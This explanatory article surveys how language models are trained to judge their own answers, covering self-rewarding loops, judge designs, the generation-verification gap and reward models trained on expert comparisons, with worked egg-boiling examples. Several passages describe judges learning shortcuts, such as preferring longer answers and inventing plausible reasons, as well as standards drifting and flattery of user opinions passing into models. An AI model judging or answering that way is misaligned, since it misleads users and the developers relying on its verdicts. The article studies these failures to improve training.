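# How language models are trained to judge their own answers and learn from the verdicts

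## What it means for a model to learn from its own judgements

To learn from its own judgements, a language model writes several answers to a question, and the same model or a copy of it grades them. A training program then adjusts the model so that answers like the well-graded ones become more likely. Researchers turned to this method because the older one, paying people to compare a model's answers, is expensive and is limited by how well people can tell good answers from bad ones. The two methods use mostly the same training process.

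### Sampling, examples and rewards

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can get different answers. A model asked four times how long to boil an egg may reply "six minutes" three times and "twelve minutes" once. The method depends on this variation because a judge cannot choose between identical answers.

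The simplest way to change the probabilities is fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's internal numbers to make each token of a good answer slightly more probable after the tokens before it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A model trained only on web text may continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy. After fine-tuning, it replies that the capital is Paris. This method requires someone to already have the good answer, and the examples don't show the model what to avoid.

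Reinforcement learning uses a reward, a number that rates what the system did, rather than a good answer to copy. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F, which receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials, heating a cold room brings more reward than heating a warm one, and the update rule makes the rewarded choice more frequent. For a language model, the question takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole answer usually counts as one action that receives one reward. Training then makes the tokens of high-reward answers more probable and those of low-reward answers less probable, without checking whether the reward is reliable. It commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

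### Learning from human feedback

A designer can write down the thermostat's reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore estimates the reward from people's choices. Lambert traces the approach to 2017 experiments in which people chose between clips of Atari play. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, introduced the recipe that became standard for language models. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 examples. People then compared answers to 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would pick. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to produce answers that scored higher.

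A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number instead of a next token. Training fits these scores to people's choices between answers. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers. People's choices are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may well be wrong, as long as it was better than the other one.

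Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one verdict from a leading model costs less than a cent. He describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with deliveries spread over six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Human comparisons also work best on answers from the current model or a closely related one, so a team that keeps improving its model has to keep buying new comparisons.

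The other difficulty, which more money does not solve, is that people cannot always tell which answer is better. A person comparing two long proofs, or two diagnoses outside their own field, may have little to go on except length, tone and layout, and a reward model will learn to predict those choices as faithfully as any others. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery of the user's opinions among the biases that can pass from preference data into finished models. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that reward models that learn from human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level", but they do not measure this. A model judge that cannot follow a proof is in the same position as the person. Training a model on its own judgements therefore relies on the hope that it can recognise good answers that it would only sometimes write.

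### The loop

AI feedback replaces human verdicts with verdicts from a model. This model, called the judge, reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict on the answer's quality or correctness. Training with a judge is a loop of four steps.

1. Sample several answers to a question from the answering model.
2. Have the judge assess them.
3. Turn the verdicts into a training signal, for instance a reward for each answer.
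4. Update the answering model, and start again with new questions.

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University ran such a loop on Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, and the egg example here uses their settings. Suppose the question is "How long should I boil an egg to keep the yolk soft?" and the model samples four answers: (1) six to seven minutes in boiling water, then cold water to stop the cooking; (2) about six minutes; (3) twelve minutes, then cold water; and (4) it depends on the egg.

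The same model now receives each answer with an instruction to grade it out of five. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, having clear and complete organisation, and showing expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a short justification before giving the score. Since scores vary between tries, Yuan and colleagues collected three for each answer and averaged them. In this example, the full answer might average 4.7, the bare "about six minutes" 3, the twelve-minute answer 2 and the evasive one 1.

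The best and worst answers become a preference pair, two answers to the same question with one marked as better. The middle two are not used, and if the best and worst scores are equal, the question yields no pair. Direct preference optimisation, an update method, then raises the probability of the full answer relative to the evasive one. A single pair changes the model very little. Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second, when the updated model wrote and graded the answers.

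Now suppose the judge does not know how long an egg takes to cook. The twelve-minute answer is relevant, complete and clear, and the grading instruction does not explicitly list truth as a criterion. The judge could easily rank that answer first, and the update would then train the model to recommend a cooking time that produces hard yolks.

### Forms of verdict

A judge can give an answer a score out of five, but *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), also describes comparisons of two answers, rankings of a whole list, category labels, explanations and suggestions for improvement. Scoring each answer separately is simple, while comparing answers works better when the differences in quality are small. Scores, comparisons and rankings can't always be converted into one another. An answer scored 5 may lose a direct comparison with one scored 4, and a judge may place A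 above B and B above C without placing A above C.

Comparisons can still be used to compute a reward. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound recordings compares each of its sampled lines of reasoning with every other one, and the average result becomes that line's reward. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows quickly: four lines make six pairs, and forty make 780. The method also keeps a separate reward for the final answer, so the comparisons mainly distinguish lines of reasoning that receive the same answer reward.

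The simplest verdict is right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which the judge sees one answer at a time, without the other options or the correct label, and its verdict becomes a binary reward. Yes-or-no verdicts can also be combined into a finer-grained score. In *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the judge returns true or false on one criterion at a time, and each criterion has its own weight. For the egg, "gives a time of six to seven minutes" might be worth three points and "mentions cooling the egg" one.

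A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer, with or without a score. For example, a critique of an answer about boiling an egg might be that the time is right but the answer never mentions whether the egg goes into cold or boiling water. The answering model can use this to improve its answer. The model in *CriticGen* (2026) scores its answer, gives the reason, proposes a repair and rewrites the answer. The rewritten version can also show how useful the critique was. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this idea to train a critic for programming problems, rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions.

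### Where the judge's standard comes from

A judge needs some standard of good work, which may come only from its general training. It can also learn a standard from experts by training to reproduce their grades, rankings or criticisms of answers. Human judgement also helped set the initial standard for Yuan and colleagues' "self-rewarding" model, despite its name. To teach the model to grade, they started with answers that people had ranked, used a model to generate evaluations of them, and kept only the evaluations whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. This left 1,630 training examples.

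Synthetic judgements are made without a person grading the answer. Another model may supply them, or they may follow from how the answers were produced. In an example from Lambert, a model writes one poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g, and then another without that condition. The first poem can be labelled the better reply to the full request before anybody has read either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. People contradict one another, and some of their errors cancel out over many comparisons, but a model tends to repeat the same error throughout the data.

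Mathematics and much of programming have a firmer source, an answer key, which lets a rule check answers against reference answers. A key can also help train a judge that will later work without one. Li and colleagues call judging without a reference answer reference-free, and consider it flexible but unreliable in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Medical advice and creative writing have no such key. Developers can instead write the standard down as general principles (Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known case) or as a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes rubric-based judging from other judging by whether the criteria are explicit, since most model judges apply unstated criteria. By that test, the five-point scale in the egg example is a small rubric, though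 it is general enough to fit almost any question.

### Three arrangements of judge and answering model

The judge may be a separate, stronger model. It adds knowledge that the answering model lacks, but running it on every sampled answer costs money, which *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) cites as a drawback. A stronger judge also makes improvement harder to interpret, because the answering model may have drawn on its own abilities or only absorbed knowledge from the judge. And the strongest model at any given time has no stronger model to judge it.

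A frozen copy of the answering model avoids these problems. The developers copy the model before training, use the unchanged copy as the judge, and update only the original. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that the standard would stay the same throughout training and any gain would come from the model's own ability. They tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics, the model scored 32.2 before training and 44.5 after training with its own copy as judge. With three larger judges, the largest with 30 billion parameters, it scored between 43.7 and 45.9. Across four such tests, no larger judge raised the score more than 1.8 points above the result with the frozen copy.

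That is a striking result for such a small judge, but the rubrics helped a good deal. The judge only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, which is much easier than knowing what good medical advice contains. The final scores also came from a model applying rubrics, so they show that the trained model met the criteria better, but they don't show how a doctor would rate its advice.

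In the remaining arrangement, one model both answers and judges, and it changes in both roles as it learns. Yuan and colleagues wanted this because a frozen reward model cannot improve while the answering model does. They also expected practice at following instructions to improve the model's grading, since grading is itself an instruction to follow. The risk is that the standard of judgement shifts as the model changes. If each round makes the judge favour long answers slightly more, the scores go up and nothing in the loop detects the problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* describes purely self-driven signals as often unstable and prone to drift. A frozen judge avoids drift but keeps the same blind spots throughout training, and the answering model may run into them at any point. To measure progress, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare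 successive versions of the model and made comparisons themselves, rather than relying on the model's own judgements.

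## When judging an answer is easier than producing one

A finished sudoku is quick to check. In the 4 by 4 version, each row, column and 2 by 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once, so there are only twelve things to check. Solving the puzzle takes longer, because a wrong digit may cause no conflict until several cells later. As the grid gets larger, checking takes only moderately more work, but the work of solving can grow exponentially, and nobody knows a method that always avoids this.

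Reasoning in words has some of the same structure. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a chain of deductions that leads from a starting point to a conclusion. Whoever writes the solution has to find a chain that holds together, while a judge only has to check whether each step follows. This is a theoretical intuition about why judging should be easier, not a measurement of whether it is easier for any particular model.

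Judging an answer can be about as hard as producing one when the check does not break down into easier steps. Confirming that Canberra is the capital of Australia takes much the same memory as answering the question. A long argument does break down into steps, but there are many of them, and the judge has to be right about nearly all. If a judge wrongly objects to one sound step in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 63% of flawless hundred-step arguments. A judge can also miss a real error, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the argument, since whatever led the model to write the faulty step will presumably lead the copy to accept it.

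### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much a judge's verdicts are worth. They take the average quality of a model's answers, give more weight to the answers that the judge scores highly, and compute the average again. The rise is the generation-verification gap:

gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

Quality here means true quality, which the researchers know from an answer key that the judge is not given. The simplest reweighting is a filter that keeps only the answers whose scores reach a threshold. A gentler version multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β gives the judge more influence. This version corresponds to reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

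Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and 40 of the answers are right. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, a gap of 24 percentage points.

The same calculation works for any judge. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). Then:

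share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gap is zero when *t* equals *f*. If 40 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 70% of both right and wrong answers keeps 28 right and 42 wrong, so the share of right answers is still 40%. If the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, the gap is negative and filtering lowers that share. The gap is also zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because filtering can't change the share when all the answers are wrong or all are right.

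A judge can be useful for filtering even if many of its verdicts are wrong. The judge in the example gives the correct verdict on 74 of the 100 answers. A much stricter judge that accepted 8% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones would be correct on only about 61, because it would reject nearly all the right answers. Yet 64% of the answers it accepted would be right, the same share as for the first judge, because the ratio of *t* to *f* is the same. However, it would accept only five answers in a hundred.

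Absolute gaps are hard to compare between models. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question, then averages the results. In the example, the model gained 24 of the 60 points available, so the relative gap is 0.40.

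They measured the gap before any training because training passes the gain on only if the updated model reproduces the filtered mix of answers, and it can also add gains unrelated to judging. In one of their tests, two models improved by more than the gap because training had taught them to put the final answer in the format the scoring program expected.

### Gaps in mathematics and sudoku

Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so that this training would not affect the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer in several ways. In the one-word method, the score is the probability that the model answers "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the written methods, the model justifies its judgment in up to 50 words, then gives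 either a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of right or wrong. In the last method, a knockout tournament, the model repeatedly picks the better of two answers.

The results below are for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The filter kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10 after a written justification.

| Parameters | Right answers before filtering | Gap in points | Relative gap |
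|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 0.016 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 0.100 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 0.137 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 0.143 |

These gaps are much smaller than the 24 points in the invented example. On GSM8K, no model in the study gained more than 8 points from any single way of judging. The relative gap rises with model size while the absolute gap does not, because larger models make fewer mistakes and have less to gain. Within each family, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in initial training. That trend appeared with written scores but not with every method. One-word judging made the answers of Qwen-1.5 14B more than 5 points worse at one threshold. The trend was also missing from two of the three assistant families tested, so the result is weaker evidence about the models that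 people actually use as judges.

Results from Song and colleagues suggest that very small models get almost nothing out of writing a judgement, though the probabilities they assign to a one-word verdict sometimes carry useful information. With written judgements, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B all gained less than one point. One-word judging improved the answers of Qwen-2 0.5B by up to 4.6 points and those of Llama 2 7B by up to 2.3, while Qwen-1.5 0.5B still gained next to nothing. These results only partly support the paper's own conclusion that the smallest models, including these three, cannot improve themselves at all.

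The researchers also let models judge one another. With the answering model fixed, the gap grew as the judge got larger, but it shrank when the same judge assessed a stronger model, since that model's remaining errors were harder to detect. A model that judges itself becomes both a larger judge and a stronger answerer as it grows, so the rise in the relative gap was not obvious beforehand.

Filtering helped some models much more than others on sudoku, even though checking a 4 by 4 solution takes only twelve easy inspections. Song and colleagues used 288 of these puzzles and gave the models explicit instructions for checking a solution. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised that to almost 26%, a far larger improvement than any in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B went from 1.7% to about 7%. But the smaller models gained less than one point or got worse, and so did Llama 3 70B,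 which is about as large as the models that improved. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in their pre-training text and very few checked sudokus, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Whatever the reason, a puzzle that is easy to check in theory helps only if the model can carry out the checks reliably.

When Song and colleagues trained models on the GSM8K answers the models themselves had accepted, then repeated the judging and training on new answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues levelled off in a similar way. Song's models became more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries, because they had settled on wrong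 answers to some problems. Filtering with an answer key prevented this loss of variety, but using a stronger model as the judge did not. An imperfect judge accepts some wrong answers in each round, and training on them makes them more common.

### Choosing between answers to the same question

An earlier and more optimistic study from Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), had models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters answer trivia questions, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks. It then asked each model for the probability that its own answer was true. These probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and more so in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that judging improves faster than answering as models grow. Models also judged an answer better when they were first shown several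 of their other answers. However, they tended to find their own answers more plausible than they should, which made judging harder.

Part of this success may come from recognising hard questions rather than bad answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right on an easy question and 10% right on a hard one. A judge that accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one raises the share of right answers from 50% overall to 90% among those accepted, without distinguishing right from wrong answers to either question. Kadavath and colleagues report accuracy on the questions where the model rated its answer more likely true than false, and this measure, one of their main ones, can rise in the same way. Recognising hard questions helps users decide when to trust a model, but it does not help choose between the answers in a preference pair, because both are answers to the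 same question.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this harder skill. A model wrote several answers to a question, then saw all of them and picked the one it judged best. The researchers compared its choice with a random pick from the same answers, across 56 combinations of model and task. The tasks covered mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the models went up to GPT-4-turbo. In 54 of the combinations, the model's choice was not statistically significantly better than the random pick.

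Song and colleagues tested some of the same base models on GSM8K, and their results are closer to these than their seemingly contradictory conclusion suggests. The table gives the gain in percentage points. The one-word column is for a filter that kept the top 30% of answers to each question.

| Base model | Picking one of several answers (Jiang and colleagues) | Written score of at least 8 (Song and colleagues) | One-word verdict (Song and colleagues) |
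|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

In both studies the gains are small, and within each model family the 70-billion-parameter model does better than the smaller ones when it picks an answer or writes a score. Much of the remaining disagreement is over how to describe a gain of two points. Jiang and colleagues compared one chosen answer with one random answer on each of 1,319 problems, and a difference of 2.2 points could easily arise by chance in a test of that size. Song and colleagues had 128 answers to each problem, which allows a more precise measurement. "Not reliably better" fairly describes Jiang and colleagues' result, but that result doesn't show that the models had no ability to judge.

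How a model judges its answers also matters. Picking the best answer from a list is a separate skill, and some models were bad at it. Llama 2 7B got 37% of trivia questions right when its answer was picked at random and 20% when it chose for itself. But Jiang and colleagues found little difference when models scored each answer separately instead, and neither extra examples nor step-by-step reasoning changed the overall result. The strongest evidence that the method matters comes from Song and colleagues, who kept only answers that passed both the one-word test and the written score. The gap for Qwen-2 1.5B was then 7.7 points, against 5.3 and 2.8 for the two tests alone. The two tests must have caught partly different errors, so a poor result from one doesn't show the limit of what the model can recognise.

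*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging text is easier than writing it, even for models with fewer than a billion parameters. In the main comparison, FLAN-T5 models from 2022 wrote a sentence using a given set of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". People decided whether each sentence was coherent and used all the words, and the model then answered the same question with yes or no. The smallest model, with 780 million parameters, wrote a good sentence 27% of the time and gave the correct verdict 42% of the time. The figures were 39% and 54% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 60% and 66% for the 11-billion-parameter model.

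The two percentages measure different things, so the higher one does not show that judging was easier. When 73% of the sentences are bad, a judge that always replies "no" is correct 73% of the time, while the smallest model was correct only 42% of the time. The gap formula better measures how useful its verdicts were. At best, the model accepted every good sentence along with most of the bad ones, and filtering would have raised the share of good sentences from 27% to about 32%. If it accepted fewer than two-thirds of the good sentences, filtering would have lowered that share.

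Pang and colleagues have better evidence from training. They trained the 780-million-parameter model using its verdicts on its own answers as rewards, with a frozen copy as the judge and no answer key. Its average accuracy on twelve reasoning tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. The verdicts therefore seem to have carried some information, but it is hard to say how much, because learning the expected format could also produce such gains, as it did for Song and colleagues. When the same model generated several answers and chose the one it judged best, it averaged only 28.4%, compared with 31.2% for its single deterministic answer. Randomly sampled answers may be worse, which would make the comparison unfair to the judge, but a model that judges much better than it answers would probably have scored higher.

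The choice of model may also have favoured Pang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues found that the weakness they describe was absent from the FLAN family. They attribute this to FLAN's pre-training objective, which differs from that of models trained only to predict the next token, a group that includes nearly all current chat models. Pang and colleagues report that training on self-judgements also improved two more recent 3-billion-parameter models, one by about 15 points on GSM8K and the other by about 14 points on programming problems, but they did not measure the gap between judging and producing answers in these models separately from the effects of training.

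### When the wrong answers are subtle

These gaps all depend on which wrong answers the judge has to reject. In one test from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a news article from a set of candidates. It chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 made most of its mistakes on long and demanding texts, where a judge has the most places to overlook an error.

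The study mainly compared models with people, although it has a reputation for showing that models write better than they judge. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 matched or beat people at producing an answer but did worse at selecting the correct one. A person who writes as well as GPT-4 would therefore probably judge better than GPT-4 does. The model can still have a positive gap, because a model whose answers are 60% right could raise that figure by filtering them, even if a person judging the same answers would have raised it further.

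The subtle-error result is more serious for self-judging. A model's own mistakes are the ones it treated as most plausible when it wrote them, so they are seldom off topic, and they become harder to spot as the model improves. Tests that use obviously wrong alternatives will therefore overstate how well a model judges its own answers in the training loop.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

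Self-judging seems least promising for factual questions, and the results of Song and colleagues support that. They tested models on 3,610 trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model got 41% right and gained at most 0.3 points from filtering. No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point, and several models in other families got slightly worse. Song and colleagues explain that if a model did not see a fact in training, judging its own answers cannot supply it. However, they report only one-word judging for this test, which was also the least stable method in mathematics.

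People often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled unaided. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, looked for the same difference in language models. They distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as in sudoku, and an aesthetic one, where a reader can recognise great prose but not write it. One advantage of studying facts is that researchers can control exactly what a model has read about them.

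Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. After every pass through the data, they tested whether each model could produce the answer, confirm the correct answer and reject a wrong one. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could do well on the yes-or-no questions but almost never produce the answer itself. More training usually closed this gap, though in one of the smaller models production never caught up with verification.

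When the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. A model may therefore be able to recognise an answer that it once knew and can no longer produce.

Changing a fact caused a different problem. The researchers rewrote the training sentences with a new answer, and the models soon gave it when asked. But they also kept confirming the old answer, because nothing in the data showed that it was no longer true. A model in this state, used as a judge, accepts both answers at the same rate, so there is no gap between their acceptance rates, even though it would give the new answer if asked directly.

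Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, which they tested on share index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor verify the most obscure facts, and they did both well for the best-documented ones. For facts in between, they were better at verifying than recalling. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. By the gap formula, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%, a gap of 37 points. More reasoning before the verdict did not improve verification overall.

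The 37 points hold only if the model would reject its own wrong scores as readily as the altered ones the researchers supplied, which is unlikely. In a related test on weekly music charts, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model that misremembers a chart or a score may well give a similarly close wrong answer.

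Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no factual gap because their trivia questions concerned well-documented facts, which models could already recall as well as they could recognize. That explanation fits poorly with a best Qwen-2 score of 41%, unless the model knew the answer to nearly every question either perfectly or not at all. The source of the wrong answers may explain the result at least as well, since models in the trivia test had to reject their own errors, while most of the evidence for a factual gap comes from errors that someone else supplied. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations directly, and Davidson and colleagues did not have models select among their own answers. Their results make a factual gap plausible for half-learned facts, but they don't show that a model could use it to correct itself.

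## Training a judge on expert judgements

Most of the models in those tests had no special training as judges. Developers can try to train a better judge on assessments by qualified people. Physicians may assess medical answers and mathematicians may assess proofs, while contractors with a few years' experience often assess everyday code.

The simplest expert judgement is a grade, such as a mark from 1 to 7 or a yes-or-no decision on whether an answer meets a criterion. The judge learns to output the same grade from the question and the answer. Experts can also rank several answers, and every pair in the ranking can then serve as a training comparison. If they attach comments to faulty lines, the judge learns to locate errors as well as describe them. A written critique gives the most information. Developers can train a model to write similar critiques, or break each critique into points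 and check whether the judge's critique covers them.

Grades from different people are hard to combine because one doctor's 5 may be another's 6. Comparisons avoid some of this problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's contractors rate four critiques side by side because people's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across many.

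### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model's scores predict which answer a person will prefer, but training also needs a number for how bad each prediction was. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after the two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))))

Here s₁ is the score of the answer the expert preferred, s₂ is the score of the other answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a doctor prefers answer A, but the model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1.5. The model's predicted probability of the doctor's choice is then 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores would give 0.31.

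Training reduces the average loss, here by raising A's score and lowering B's. The push on each score equals one minus the predicted probability of the expert's choice, so it is 0.73 here and would be 0.02 if A already led by four points. Training therefore concentrates on the comparisons that the model gets wrong, which unfortunately include those where the expert made a mistake.

The loss also depends on how much the experts disagree. If three in four experts prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A scores 1.1 points higher than B, which corresponds to a predicted 75% chance that an expert prefers A. If the experts split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal. Nearly equal scores may therefore mean either that the answers are equally good or that experts disagree about them.

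A judge that outputs only a score gives no reasons and cannot work through an answer in writing before it decides. On the mathematical part of *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long answers, most score-only judges were right about 70% of the time, while judges that write text reached more than 90%.

### Learning to write reasons

Writing out the reasoning behind every verdict would take experts a lot of time, so a model can write it instead. The model sees the question and two answers but not the expert's choice. It writes an assessment and picks a winner, and a program keeps the assessment only if the model picked the same answer as the expert. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the judge on the kept assessments. Yuan and colleagues filtered the first judgements for their self-rewarding model in much the same way.

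*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to about 109,000 pairs with existing preference labels. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters wrote the assessments in four steps. It listed the differences between the two answers, with quotations, and marked each difference as material or superficial. For two answers about boiling an egg, a different cooking time would be material and a bulleted list superficial. The model then wrote grading criteria from the question and this list, without seeing the full answers, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a choice it had already made. It then applied each criterion to both answers and chose a winner. The researchers discarded assessments that misquoted the answers and fine-tuned judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 of the remaining examples.

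Reinforcement learning lets the judge learn from its own assessments instead of copying another model's. The judge assesses the same pair several times, and each assessment gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. A common update method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.75, so the reward for a right verdict is 0.25 above average and the reward for a wrong one is 0.75 below. The update uses these differences in place of the rewards. If all eight verdicts are right, every difference is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Chen and colleagues therefore used only pairs on which the fine-tuned judge had been right in two to six of eight attempts.

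A more detailed reward can also help. The judge described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scores two answers for helpfulness and ranks them. In 78% of groups of attempts, every attempt ranked the same answer first. The developers gave four points for a correct ranking and subtracted points for scores far from their targets, scores that contradicted the ranking, and verdicts that a program could not read. Attempts with the same ranking could then earn different rewards. During training, the scores kept moving closer to their targets even though ranking accuracy did not keep improving.

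### Right verdicts with invented reasons

When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge can easily be right by luck. Suppose a model assesses 100 pairs, reasons soundly about 80 of them and guesses on the other 20. About ten guesses will match the expert's choice, so the filter keeps about 90 assessments, and one in nine of those contains unsound reasoning. Reinforcement learning would fully reward the same ten guesses. The problem is smaller in mathematics, where faulty working seldom leads to the right number.

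Shortcuts are a bigger problem than guesses because they match the experts' verdicts more often, so training reinforces them more. If experts usually prefer the longer answer, a judge can learn to pick it and then write a plausible explanation. It might correctly choose an answer that recommends boiling an egg for six minutes over one that recommends twelve, but only because the six-minute answer is longer. It would then choose wrongly when the twelve-minute answer is longer.

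*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to check the judge's reasons. The dataset had 60,000 pairs with a known preference, but only 12,000 had a critique written by a person. The method extends those critiques to the rest of the data.

1. A large model turns each human critique into a list of key points that a sound assessment should cover.
2. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such a list from the question and the two answers alone. It can then produce lists for pairs without a human critique.
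3. Another model, the verifier, compares the judge's critique with the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score for the critique.

With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the score is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a judge covers two of four points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong, its critique scores 4/7, or 0.57. Omitting the wrong point too would have raised the score to 0.67, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, where q is the critique's score and λ sets its weight, and 0 for a wrong verdict, however good the critique is.

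A lucky guess with worthless reasons therefore still receives a reward of 1. Chen and colleagues instead multiply the reward for a right verdict by how closely its reasons match a reference list, so a right verdict with no matching reasons receives nothing. However, their reference lists come from the large model's filtered assessments rather than from people. If a lucky guess passed the filter, its invented reasons were added to the list. Both methods can also penalise a valid objection that is missing from the list.

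Li, Wang and colleagues added a remedy for pairs that the judge gets wrong on every attempt. The judge revises one attempt using the key points and the verifier's labels, without being told the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original in the update. Because there are only two options, some revisions will succeed by luck, and the researchers acknowledge that a revision with the right verdict may not have better reasons. They also kept training the rubric generator, rewarding it for lists under which critiques with right verdicts scored higher than critiques with wrong ones.

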